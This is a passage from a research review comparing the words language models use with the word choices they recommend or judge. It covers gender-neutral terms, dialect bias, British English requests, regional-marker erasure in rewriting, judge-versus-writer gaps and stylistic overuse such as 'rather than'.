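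where 0.22 is 0.96 − 0.74. The paper doesn't state the scale, but logit is the usual one for this type of regression. The main alternative, probit, would put Llama 2's baseline for singular "they" at about 0.01%, which is too low to be believable.

The table converts the job-title coefficients for the GPT and Llama models in the same way. Each figure is the neutral title's estimated share, in percent, for a typical sentence and name. Both questions use the "complete the sentence" wording.

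| Model | Direct | "Most likely" word | "Best" word | Direct, alternatives named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 31 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| text-davinci-002 | 26 | 25 | 30 | 58 |
| text-davinci-003 | 30 | 33 | 39 | 70 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23 | 19 | 23 | 32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26 | 21 | 24 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 26 | 29 | 45 |

Replacing "most likely" with "best" changes only the value expressed in the question, and it raised the neutral share in all six models by about three to six points. However, asking for the most likely word had lowered the share below the direct share in five of them. The two effects nearly cancel in the Llama models, where the share for the "best" word is within about a point of the direct share. Comparing these last two shares comes closest to testing the complaint that a chatbot recommends one word and uses another.

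Similar averages don't support the headline claim of inconsistency, though they don't prove consistency. The two davinci models fit that claim better, and they are also the ones in the table with post-training. But Flan-T5 models were also trained to follow instructions and showed no regular pattern, so it is unclear whether post-training widens the gap.

Naming the alternatives had a much larger effect, but it might not reflect a value. For job titles, the opening line listed all three words, and language models tend to repeat words from their prompts. This repetition would most increase the use of a rare word such as "congressperson". In Llama 3.1, listing the alternatives raised the share of neutral words more than requesting gender-inclusive language did (coefficients of 0.74 and 0.62), which repetition explains more easily than ideology does.

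The pronoun version avoids this problem because its opening, "You are choosing what pronoun to use", doesn't contain any of the options. By the same conversion, this opening raised the share of "they" from about 4% to 8% in Llama 3.1, and from 5% to 32% in text-davinci-003. Repetition can't explain the second increase, so at least one post-trained model substantially changed its choice of pronoun when the prompt merely mentioned that there was a choice.

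The largest effect in the experiment is the least relevant to consistency. When the opening gave Hayden's pronouns as they/them, Llama 3.1's share for "they" rose from about 4% to 80%. The prompt had supplied a new fact about Hayden, so the model was right to shift, and its error was the remaining 20%. The request for inclusive language is similar, since it specifies which value the model should apply.

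Most later work on gendered wording measures which words models use, but doesn't ask which they recommend. *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs* (2025) examined both probabilities and generated completions, and found that English-language models were unlikely to use "they" for one person. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) also studied generated text, and found that Claude 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 sometimes fell back on "they" as a neutral pronoun, but less often than the researchers had expected.

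*Man Made Language Models?* (2025) examined masculine generics, which are masculine forms used for people in general. In free responses from six models, it found gender-inclusive markers at rates of 0.09% to 0.92% and neutral markers at rates of about 9% to 13%.

Newer chatbots sometimes choose neutral words without being asked. *ProText* (2026) gives examples of GPT and Gemini models rewriting longer texts. In one, the model refers to a customer who mentions "my husband" as "the customer" and writes "their husband", where a careless writer might have assumed the customer was a woman. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. None of these results shows whether a current chatbot that recommends "congressperson" also uses it in its own writing.

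### What models say about a variety and what they associate with it

Research on regional and non-standard varieties has examined stated attitudes more closely. Sociolinguists distinguish explicit attitudes, which people form through deliberate thought, from implicit attitudes, which arise automatically. People may say that all dialects are equal and still think less of a job applicant with a certain accent. In research on language models, however, "explicit" usually means that the prompt asked for the attitude openly, and "implicit" means that the researchers inferred it from another task.

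*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises experiments from 2024 in which Hofmann and colleagues found a large gap of this type. They adapted the matched-guise method, in which people hear the same speaker's words in different dialects and describe the speaker. In their version, models described the writers of texts in African American English or Standard American English. The models' descriptions were comparatively favourable when a prompt named African Americans, but much more negative when dialect was the only hint of race. The gap was especially large in models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

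Newer work also finds these negative associations. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements related to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin was judged most negatively overall. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models showed more dialect bias when they rated equivalent tweets together than when they rated them separately. A forced choice between two texts may therefore show a stronger preference than separate ratings would.

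Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, measured implicit and explicit attitudes in people and in seven models. Straattaal ("street language") developed in multicultural Dutch cities and takes words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. "Doekoe", for example, means money.

In the indirect test, the prompt listed words from Straattaal and standard Dutch and two names, one associated with a migration background and one not. The model had to assign each word to one of the names. The score is the number of stereotypical pairings minus the number of opposite ones, divided by the total, so a score of 0.80 means about 90% of pairings were stereotypical. In the direct test, the model rated each variety from 0 to 100 on several scales, including whether its speakers have a migration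 background and how positive or negative the variety is.

The second and third columns of the table show the difference in ratings between the two varieties. A positive number means the model associated Straattaal more strongly with migration, or rated it less favourably, than standard Dutch.

| Model | Word test (−1 to 1) | Migration rating gap | Negative rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
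| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 | 44 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 | 29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 | −18 | −10 |

The 83 people in the main experiment had average gaps of 45 points on migration and 44 on the negative rating. Most of the models thus associate Straattaal with migration about as strongly as people do, but appear to rate it much less negatively.

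But the favourable ratings partly depend on the prompts. The averages combine prompts that told the model to answer as a Straattaal user, prompts that told it to answer as a non-user, and prompts that did neither. Answering as a user rather than a non-user moved the gap between Straattaal and standard Dutch by 68 points on the positive-to-negative scale, enough for the models to rate Straattaal higher. If the three kinds of prompt count equally, the average gap without an instruction is about 25 points. Because the stated attitudes change this much with the assigned speaker, they are weak evidence of a stable attitude.

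Naming the varieties and social groups also strengthened the stereotypical pairings, raising the word-test score by 0.36 on average. Hofmann and colleagues had found the opposite for African Americans, whom models described more favourably when the prompt named them. The results may differ because the two tests measure different things. Straattaal developed among people with migrant backgrounds, so a model that assigns "doekoe" to Mohamed may be reproducing a demographic fact, whereas a model that describes a writer as lazy because of a dialect is producing an insult. Post-training is more likely to have discouraged insults than demographic associations.

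The direct and indirect measures correlated at 0.58 across the seven models and three kinds of instruction. When the word test named the categories, the correlation rose to 0.67 (or 0.73, as given elsewhere in the paper). In people, direct ratings and a reaction-time test correlated at only 0.19. The model correlation shows only that models with stronger stereotypes on one measure tend to have stronger ones on the other. It doesn't show that each model's two results match, so it isn't evidence that models are more consistent than people. Gemma 3 12B, for example, clearly favoured the stereotypical pairings in the word test but rated the two varieties almost equally on migration.

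Oldenhof and colleagues also doubt that the word test measures implicit attitudes. When they gave a version of it to 40 Dutch speakers, 100 of the 160 completed tests were entirely stereotypical. This suggests that people had noticed the two categories and were sorting the words deliberately. The test doesn't ask for attitudes directly, but nothing shows that the answers are automatic, in people or in models. Neither task had models write ordinary text, so the results can't show whether a model that judges Straattaal negatively would avoid its words.

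### Asking for one English and getting another

When a user requests British English, the model's own preference between variants should no longer matter. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, tested this in free-form writing by asking ten models to answer general questions in about 50 words, first in "English" and then in "British English". The researchers removed questions that contained any word from their 1,813 pairs of American and British variants, so that the question wouldn't suggest a spelling.

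A classifier then labelled each answer American or British by comparing its short word sequences with their frequencies in American and British books. With no variety specified, it labelled 66% to 79% of answers American, depending on the model and the type of question. The request for British English reduced this, but not to zero:

| Model | Formal questions: default | Formal: British requested | Informal questions: default | Informal: British requested |
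|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

The drop from 79% to 45% shows that the instruction worked to a considerable extent, but the 45% in the first row is not the rate at which GPT-4o disobeyed. The classifier has to give every answer one of two labels, and fifty words about photosynthesis may contain nothing distinctively British, however carefully the model follows the instruction. The classifier was right on 93% of 1,500 news passages, but those came from an American and a British news outlet and may have been easier to tell apart than short answers. The percentages also don't show how many of the remaining answers contained "color" or "sidewalk".

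String probabilities show the same pattern as the free text. Nayeem and Rafiei also compared sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens. All ten models tested, five base models and their post-trained counterparts, assigned the British version a lower probability on average. The difference was larger after post-training in all five families.

Other reports that models drift back towards American English are more anecdotal. Ugwuanyi cites the linguist Christian Mair's observation that ChatGPT often returns to American norms after a request to keep to British ones. When another linguist, Maria Kuteeva, asked ChatGPT-4 to rewrite an academic abstract in Nigerian English, it exaggerated the variety's features and drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, a different language variety. This was a single prompt, but it illustrates a second kind of error. The model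 may have learned that a variety differs from the standard without learning how much its speakers vary their language to suit the occasion, for example between an academic abstract and a chat with friends.

*DiaLLM* (2026) argues that current models can understand several varieties of English but tend to answer all of them in a flattened Standard American English. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that when researchers generated dialect by directly applying a catalogue of its grammatical features, native speakers found the result exaggerated and often old-fashioned.

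A model's claim to know a variety is therefore weak evidence that it can write in it. The title of *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) is a question ("Do you understand me?") that Platzgummer asked several models in her South Tyrolean dialect. They answered that they did. This might have been true, since the dialect is close to other Bavarian varieties and to standard German. But no model officially supports the dialect, and the large multilingual benchmarks omit it, so users have little evidence beyond the model's own answer. Even if a model does understand the dialect, that doesn't establish that it can reply in it.

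### Rewriting someone else's English

A chatbot's edits reveal preferences that it may not state. For example, "Kindly do the needful" is an established expression in Indian English. A chatbot that changes it to "Please complete the task" has treated it as something to correct, even if it would say that all varieties of English are equal.

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, measured how often this happens. They used five open-weight models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to rewrite 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English. Each model rewrote every text with three different prompts. One asked for a more professional and grammatically correct version, another asked for better clarity and grammar, and the third added an instruction to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions".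 A program then checked the output for 108 regional markers.

Under the first prompt, the models removed 53.1% of all markers. They removed 71.5% of pragmatic markers, which express politeness or the relationship between writer and reader, such as "Respected sir". They removed 56.3% of syntactic markers, such as "discuss about", and 37.1% of lexical markers, such as "prepone" (to bring forward).

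The paper's other main figure, the average erasure rate, was much lower, at 11.6% for the first prompt, 9.3% for the second and 8.2% with the instruction to preserve regional expressions. The definition of that rate doesn't explain the difference from 53.1%. The rate is supposed to cover only texts with at least one marker, and the researchers say they selected texts on that basis. But they count 624 markers in 1,490 texts, so most of the texts can't have contained any. The most likely explanation is that texts without markers were counted as zero erasure, which lowered the average.

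If so, 53.1% is the better estimate of how often the models remove a marker under the first prompt. The instruction to preserve markers would still reduce removals by 29% in relative terms, because the same texts would dilute the average under every prompt. The models would then remove about 38% of the markers that the user had asked them to keep.

Deleting a regional expression is a failure when the writer has asked to keep it. A writer who asks only for a "more professional" email may want "Respected sir" removed, and a model can't easily tell. Counting the expressions that remain somewhat overstates how well models follow the instruction to preserve them. With that instruction, Mistral 7B deleted fewer expressions outright, but the share of cases that Navneet and colleagues call false preservation rose from 8% to 23%. In these cases "kindly" remained, but the rewritten sentence no longer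 conveyed the respect for rank that the word carries in Indian English.

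## Wording that depends on context: the same model as judge and as writer

In most sentences, only one of "a" and "the" suits what the reader already knows. The choice has a right answer, as subject-verb agreement does, but that answer depends on the context. Researchers can therefore give a model the same item twice, once to judge the wording and once to supply it, and score both results against the same answer key.

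Sieker and Zarrieß tested 14 post-trained models as both judges and writers in April 2026. Ten were open-weight, including M-Prometheus 14B, which its developers built to judge other models' output. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study scored what the models wrote, which was a single missing word in two of its three settings.

### "A banana" or "the banana"

The setting closest to everyday word choice used short German stories about fruit. An invented English equivalent is "Anna bought a banana and three apples. She gave XXXX banana to her brother."

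The right word is "the", because it presupposes, or takes for granted, that the story contains exactly one banana, and it does. "A" presupposes less. Under a principle linguists call Maximize Presupposition, speakers should use the word that presupposes more whenever the context supports it. "She gave a banana to her brother" is grammatical, but it suggests that she gave away some other banana. If Anna had given away an apple, "the apple" would be wrong, because she had three. Other items contrasted "both" with "all".

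As a writer, the model chose one of two given words to fill a gap in the story. As a judge, it read a completed story and answered "A" for appropriate or "N" for not appropriate. A model that fills the gap with "a" but answers "N" to "She gave a banana to her brother" judges correctly but writes the wrong word.

The table gives the results for nine of the models, in percent. The last two columns split the writing score by whether the model judged the same item correctly.

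| Model | Judging | Writing | Writing, item judged correctly | Writing, item misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 45 | 41.3 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 | 60 | 58.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 98 | 42 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 75 | 73.0 | 94.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 97 | 78 | 78.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 67 | 64.4 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 97 | 97.2 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
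| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ten of the 14 models judged better than they wrote, and the average advantage for judging across all 14 was about 16 points. The largest advantage, 71 points for OLMo 2 13B, is hard to interpret because only 38% of that model's written answers were in a usable format. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had perfect scores as writers but lower scores as judges. However, the judges saw one sentence at a time, which tends to produce less accurate judgements than a forced choice, so those two models might have lost fewer points if they had seen both versions together.

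If a model used the same knowledge to judge and to write, it should write better on the items it judges correctly. Most models wrote slightly or much worse on those items. GPT-4o misjudged about 8% of items but wrote the right word for all of them, so it made all its writing errors on items it had judged correctly.

Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a bad choice may interfere with making a good one, but their results for each word offer a simpler explanation. Where the story required "the", most models judged almost perfectly but picked "the" no more often than chance. Where it required "a", many almost always wrote "a", while some were less reliable at rejecting an unnecessary "the". The writing errors therefore came mostly from stories that required "the", and at least some of the judging errors came from stories that required "a". That alone would make the two scores look opposed,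 without either role interfering with the other. The models may favour "a" because the story has already used it ("a banana"), an explanation Sieker and Zarrieß had proposed for the same bias in older models.

### False assumptions and missing colours

A second setting comes closer to ordinary generation, because the models wrote whole answers. The question "How old is the current king of France?" assumes that France has a king, and a good answer points out that it doesn't. Sieker and Zarrieß reused answers to politically sensitive German prompts that also contained false assumptions. The answers came from two earlier studies, in which people had labelled each one as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear. For the writing test, an answer was correct if it rejected the assumption. For the judging test, they showed a model the prompt, a statement of the false assumption and an answer,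 and checked whether it chose the same label as the human annotators. Only three of the 14 models had answers with human labels.

| Model | Scenarios: judging | Scenarios: writing | Claims: judging | Claims: writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 2% | 38% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 16% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 84% | 63% | 38% |

Picking one of three labels at random would be right a third of the time, so Mistral's scores are hardly evidence that it can judge. GPT-4o's 25-point advantage on the second data set is more convincing, although the judge's prompt made the task easier by stating the false assumption, which the writer had to detect unaided.

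In the scenarios, GPT-4o had rejected the false assumption in 97% of the items it judged correctly and in only 3% of those it misjudged. This difference alone doesn't show that its judging and writing go together, because a judge that labelled every answer the same way could produce the same result. If GPT-4o was judging its own answers, labelling them all "rejected" would be right exactly when it had written an answer that rejected the assumption.

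The remaining setting, in English, tests logic more than wording. The model read a set of statements and a conclusion. As a judge, it answered "True" or "False" to whether the conclusion followed. As a writer, it filled in a missing colour word to make the conclusion follow. Llama 3.1 8B judged 51% of items correctly but completed only 3%. Guessing would also get about half the judgements right, but it would be much less likely to produce a valid colour. GPT-5 was perfect in both roles, and no other model judged more than 56% correctly, so most of the gaps here don't show that a model judges well but writes poorly. Formatting failures also counted as errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge because only 5% of its answers were in the required form.

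In this setting, a model's accuracy as judge and as writer reveals little about how consistent it is between the two roles. Phi-4 was correct on 45% of items as judge and 48% as writer, and Mistral 7B on 56% and 48%. The item-level figures imply that Phi-4 was right in both roles or wrong in both on about 97% of items, and Mistral on about 23%. For GPT-4o, the effect of a correct judgement on the chance of correct writing ranged from an increase of 94 percentage points in the king-of-France scenarios to a decrease of 36 in the fruit stories. So even within one model, a correct judgement doesn't reliably predict correct writing.

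### A model's answer and its own check

Computer scientists call this kind of mismatch the generator–validator gap. It is the difference between a model's answers and its judgements of whether those answers are correct. An earlier method measured the gap by asking a model to check its own answers and counting how often it approved them.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, object that the older measure covers only the answers a model is most likely to give. Gemma 2 2B, a small base model, gives "fruit" as its most probable continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The older measure catches this error but misses the opposite one, where the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal but gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

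Their stricter version compares scores over all the candidate answers, likely or not:

generator score = log [p ÷ (1 − p)]

validator score = log [P("Yes") ÷ P("No")]

Here p is the probability of the candidate answer's first token after the unfinished sentence, and the validator score comes from a yes-or-no question about the same candidate. The two scores should rise and fall together, so the measure of consistency is their correlation multiplied by 100.

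As with raw agreement, a high correlation may only mean that both scores are accurate, so Rodriguez and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for right and wrong answers. Two of their four tasks concern words. One is to identify which category a thing belongs to, as with the poodle, and the other is to choose a word that could replace another in a given sentence. Each cell shows the correlation before and after the training described below.

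| Task and base model | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, Gemma 2 2B | 76.4 → 94.2 | 54.8 → 87.5 | 45.1 → 89.0 |
| Categories, Llama 3.2 3B | 78.5 → 95.0 | 55.7 → 88.9 | 44.1 → 90.2 |
| Replacement words, Gemma 2 2B | 58.4 → 76.6 | 32.8 → 67.6 | 36.5 → 60.4 |
| Replacement words, Llama 3.2 3B | 53.8 → 80.0 | 27.0 → 67.8 | 32.5 → 64.2 |

Consistency was lower for replacement words, which are closer to ordinary questions about wording. Among suitable replacements, these models were only slightly more likely to answer "Yes" for the words they were more likely to produce.

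RankAlign is also the name of the training method. It takes two candidate answers with clearly different generator probabilities and adjusts the model until "Yes" is more probable for the likelier one. For each pair, the training minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log P("Yes" | q₁) − log P("Yes" | q₂) ] )

where q₁ is the yes-or-no question about the likelier answer, q₂ is the question about the other, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The paper's abstract reports that this closed the gap by 31.8% on average, but its results section gives the figure as an average gain of 31.8 points in correlation. The gains on the word tasks in the table are smaller, at about 17 to 26 points. The improvement carried over to words that had not appeared in training, and training on categories also improved consistency on replacement words.

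This training makes the model's judgements match its word choices, whether or not those choices are right, so greater consistency does not guarantee better word choice. One test of the generator on replacement words was whether it ranked good candidates among the 100 most probable tokens and bad ones outside them. Gemma's accuracy on this test fell from 77.7% to 51.1%, about the level of guessing, and Llama's fell almost as far. The accuracy of a post-trained version of the same Llama model barely fell, but its correlation also rose less, from 49.7 to 65.3.

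### Recalling phrases and ranking them

An older, less formal test also found that models did better when given options. In 2025, English-Corpora.org, a site that hosts large searchable collections of text, published *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*. It asked GPT-4o and Gemini for the five most frequent phrases of 30 types, such as "dark" followed by a noun, and compared their answers with the top five in two collections, one of a billion words and one of 14 billion. A perfect answer scored 10 points. On the 16 types with more distinctive meanings, GPT-4o averaged 3.28 and Gemini 4.41. On the other 14, such as "* point *", GPT-4o averaged 2.86 and Gemini 3.29.

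For "dark", GPT-4o suggested "dark night", "dark sky", "dark room", "dark shadow" and "dark cloud". None was in the top five of either collection. The top five in the smaller collection were "dark side", "dark hair", "dark matter", "dark eyes" and "dark ages". When GPT-4o ranked a list containing both sets, it put "dark side", "dark matter" and "dark ages" above all its own suggestions.

The site concluded that both models usually ranked phrases well, but it tested ranking on only four types and gave no statistic. The published rankings allow a rough check. Each model ranked eight lists, and a perfect ranking would put 40 genuinely frequent phrases in the top fives. GPT-4o put 31 there, compared with about 20 for a random order. Gemini put 24 there, compared with about 22 for a random order. The claim therefore holds for GPT-4o but barely for Gemini. Both tasks asked about frequency, so the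 test compares two kinds of metalinguistic judgement and doesn't show which phrases either model uses in its own writing.

### A contradiction or an easier task?

Producing and understanding language can involve different questions, so a difference between them isn't necessarily a fault. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a well-known human example in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*. After "John praised Bill", people tend to continue with something about Bill, since the praise was presumably for something Bill did. But if the next sentence begins with "He", they are more likely to take it to mean John than their own continuations would suggest.

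This is reasonable because speakers use pronouns more readily for the subject of the previous sentence. Suppose that 30% of continuations are about John and 70% about Bill, and that writers use "he" for John 80% of the time but for Bill only 40%. Then

P(John | "he") = (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 46%

The same person can therefore expect John 30% of the time before the pronoun and 46% after it, without contradiction.

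Lam and colleagues tested four post-trained models with 271 verbs and four kinds of prompt. In people, interpretation favours the subject more than production does, by 16.8 points after verbs like "infuriated" and 35.2 after verbs like "praised". Llama 3.3 70B came close, with 20.8 and 31 points, but only when it had to answer "Yes" or "No". Both Llama models and GPT-4o showed some asymmetry in the human direction with certain prompts, but no other combination of model and prompt came as close to the human figures. Qwen 2.5 32B didn't show the asymmetry with any prompt. Results were generally least human-like when the models had to continue the story. In the yes-or-no version, even the "production" task was a question about whom the next sentence would mention. The closest match to people therefore compares two judgements and doesn't show that the model writes as people do.

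Word frequency can also separate the two roles without a contradiction. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for the same event, so a good judge should accept both, but a good writer will usually choose the common one. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, conclude from such cases that generator and validator scores shouldn't be expected to match until the generator score has been corrected for how common each answer is. One correction is

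corrected score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)

On a task that asked for members of a category, correcting for frequency raised the correlation for Gemma 2 9B from 31.5 to 50.0 before any training. On a programming task with a larger Gemma model, the same correction lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4. Frequency therefore explains some of the gap on category words, but much of it remains.

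The banana item is harder to explain in these ways, because "a" and "the" are both very common, only one is right, and a guess would be right half the time in either role. But the models' poor writing may still come from uncertainty. Sieker and Zarrieß switched off sampling for the open-weight models, so a model that gives "a" a probability of 51% always writes "a", just as it would at 99%. At 51% the model is nearly undecided, and judging may be an easier way to draw out what it knows, whereas at 99% it strongly prefers a word that it rejects as a judge.

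A researcher could tell these cases apart by having the model fill each gap 50 times and asking it 50 times, in separate conversations, which of the two completed stories is better, showing them in both orders. Both tasks would then have the same context and the same two options. If the writing errors came mainly from items where the model wrote "a" about half the time, the task would be the more likely explanation. If the model wrote "a banana" in 48 of 50 attempts but chose "the banana" in 48 of 50 comparisons, its judgement would contradict its use. Having the model continue the story freely, from a prompt that didn't mention the two words, would show whether the contradiction extends to ordinary generation.

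## Style: the words models favour and what they say about them

In most of the experiments described so far, models filled gaps, chose between options or assigned probabilities to sentences that somebody else had written. Researchers studying style have instead counted words in large amounts of text that models wrote at length, which is close to what users see, but they have rarely asked the same models about those words.

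### How researchers measure overuse

A model overuses a word if it uses the word more often than people do in comparable text. The simplest measure is a ratio:

excess ratio = model's uses per million words ÷ people's uses per million words

*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares standard collections of English and Czech writing with matching collections written by models. In English, the models used "testament to" 222 times per million words, about 32 times the human rate of 7 per million. The phrase came mainly from post-trained models and was rare or absent in base models. Even at the models' rate, it appears only once in about 4,500 words, so most chatbot answers don't contain it.

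The ratio breaks down when people never used the word. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranks words by a logarithmic score, and its English figures fit the formula

score = ln [ (model count + 0.5) ÷ (human count + 0.5) ]

"Additionally" tops the English list with a score of 6.74, from 421 uses by models and none by people. "Emphasize" is second with 5.75, from 5,180 uses by models and 16 by people. Adding 0.5 keeps the ratio finite, but it makes the top of the list sensitive to small changes in the human counts. Two human uses of "additionally" would have lowered its score to 5.13, below that of "emphasize".

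Model text should also be compared with human text of the same kind. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) compared 67 grammatical features of model and human writing in five kinds of English text, including conversation, news and fiction. They first measured how much two random samples of human text of the same kind differ, then checked whether model text differed from human text by more than that. Text from all seven open-weight models did, and which model came closest to human text depended on the kind of text.

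Without a comparison with human writing, a word that suits the topic can look like a model's habit. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, but human poets often write about light too. Gemma 3's use of "plea" is harder to explain by genre. The word appeared in 26% to 53% of its poems, depending on the model's size, and in no more than 2% of any other model's. Nearly all models share some other favourites. *Antislop* (2025), which did use a human baseline, lists "flickered" among the 120 most over-represented words for 98.5% of the 67 models tested.

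### "Rather than" and its rivals

Most of these counts cover single words and don't show which variants each word replaced. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counts several phrases used for similar purposes in research papers on language technology. The figures are uses per 1,000 words.

| Phrase | 2019 papers | 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
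| rather than | 0.134 | 0.993 |
| instead of | 0.165 | 0.105 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 | 0.007 |

"Rather than" made up 41% of uses of the three phrases in 2019 and 90% in 2026. The phrases' combined rate also more than tripled, so the later papers drew more contrasts and used "rather than" for a larger share of them.

Nobody knows how much of the text in the 2026 papers came from models, so Zamaraeva and colleagues had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For 200 papers from 2019, GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" 1.98 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.11 in the originals. On a smaller set, three recent Claude models used it 0.72 to 0.89 times, compared with 0.07 in the originals. But GPT-4o, from 2024, used it slightly less than the human writers did, so not all chatbots overuse it.

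### "Not X, but Y" in Mandarin

Counts alone can't show whether a particular use was justified, so Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) combined counting with judgements of context in *Not X, but When*. They studied *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which Chinese internet users often cite as a sign of machine writing, as English speakers do with "it's not X, it's Y".

Five commercial models gave 5,285 usable answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts. The human text for comparison included exam answers, student essays and replies to questions online. People used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 characters. The models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often, at rates of 2.38 for GLM 5.3 Flash, 3.41 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.59 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.75 for Qwen 3.8 Flash and 8.68 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The human baseline is fairly weak because the people were answering different prompts and used the construction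 only 38 times in total.

Peng and colleagues then sorted individual uses by whether the context called for them. One of their examples is "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", meaning that slow storage, not the processor, is limiting a computer's speed. If the user has reported that a faster processor didn't help, the contrast is substantive, because it addresses a possibility somebody had reason to consider. If nothing in the context has suggested the processor, the contrast is unlicensed. If the answer has already ruled the processor out, it is redundant. Unlicensed and redundant uses are both "optional", meaning correct but unneeded. A use is defective if, for example, it denies something true or attributes a view to somebody who doesn't hold it.

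Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 307 uses from the models' answers as substantive, optional or defective, and people reviewed the labels. 52.8% were optional and only 1.3% were defective. These shares are approximate, because two people with a background in linguistics who independently labelled 100 cases agreed on the category in 77 of them.

The last two columns give a rough estimate of how often each type occurs per 10,000 characters. Each figure is the type's share multiplied by the overall rate, which is 5.16 for the five models on average and 0.94 for humans.

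| Type of use | Share, models | Share, people | Rate, models | Rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% | 2.37 | 0.60 |
| Unlicensed | 24.1% | 12.1% | 1.24 | 0.11 |
| Redundant | 28.0% | 21.2% | 1.45 | 0.20 |
| Other | 2.0% | 3.0% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

On these figures, the models used unlicensed contrasts about eleven times as often as people did. They also used substantive contrasts, which the context supported, about four times as often, possibly because the prompts gave them more misconceptions to correct. The human shares are uncertain because they come from only 33 uses, which another model labelled without human review. But removing every unlicensed contrast might still leave the construction far more common than in human writing.

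### Do models also favour it as judges?

Peng and colleagues next tested whether models prefer the construction when they evaluate text. They made two edited versions of each answer, one that reversed the contrast ("Y, not X") and one that kept only Y.

Five reward models scored the versions. Developers train reward models to predict which answers human raters would prefer, then use the scores in post-training. Where the contrast was optional, three of the five scored the original higher than the reversed version in 68% to 77% of comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth favoured the original less strongly, and the fifth favoured the reversed version. The three still favoured the original when Peng and colleagues kept only pairs that a separate model had scored equally on general quality.

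Two chatbots, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also compared whole answers, seeing each pair in both orders. A score of 1 means a strong preference for the original, 0 a strong preference for the edited version, and 0.5 a tie. For unlicensed contrasts, the average scores were:

| Judge | Original against Y only | Original against "Y, not X" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.630 | 0.563 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.519 | 0.517 |

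Claude's preference for keeping the contrast was almost the same whether the context called for it (0.632) or not (0.630). Part of this may have been a preference for fuller answers, because keeping only Y removes content. The preference was about half as strong when the alternative reversed the order, which removes nothing. GPT-6.1 Sol's preference was too slight to matter much in either comparison.

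One answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, included the claim that he won "not because he finally won" but because he had given more than twenty years for his redemption. Nobody had suggested that the title was only about winning. A judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it to the reversed version.

In this study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled many contrasts as unneeded when instructions led it through specific questions about the context, and human reviewers then checked those labels. When it had to pick the better answer, it tended to favour the one with such contrasts. A model can therefore recognise that a phrase is unneeded when asked about it directly and still prefer a text that contains it.

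Neither judge was among the five models that wrote the answers, so the experiment doesn't compare any model's judgement with its own use. It does suggest that some models favour the construction as judges and others favour it as writers. If so, judgement and use may match fairly well here, but both differ from what the context calls for.

The construction also became more common during post-training in open-weight models. Peng and colleagues tested twelve models from five families. In every family, the version trained on example answers used it more than the base model. In the two families with a later version trained on preferences between answers, that version used it even more.

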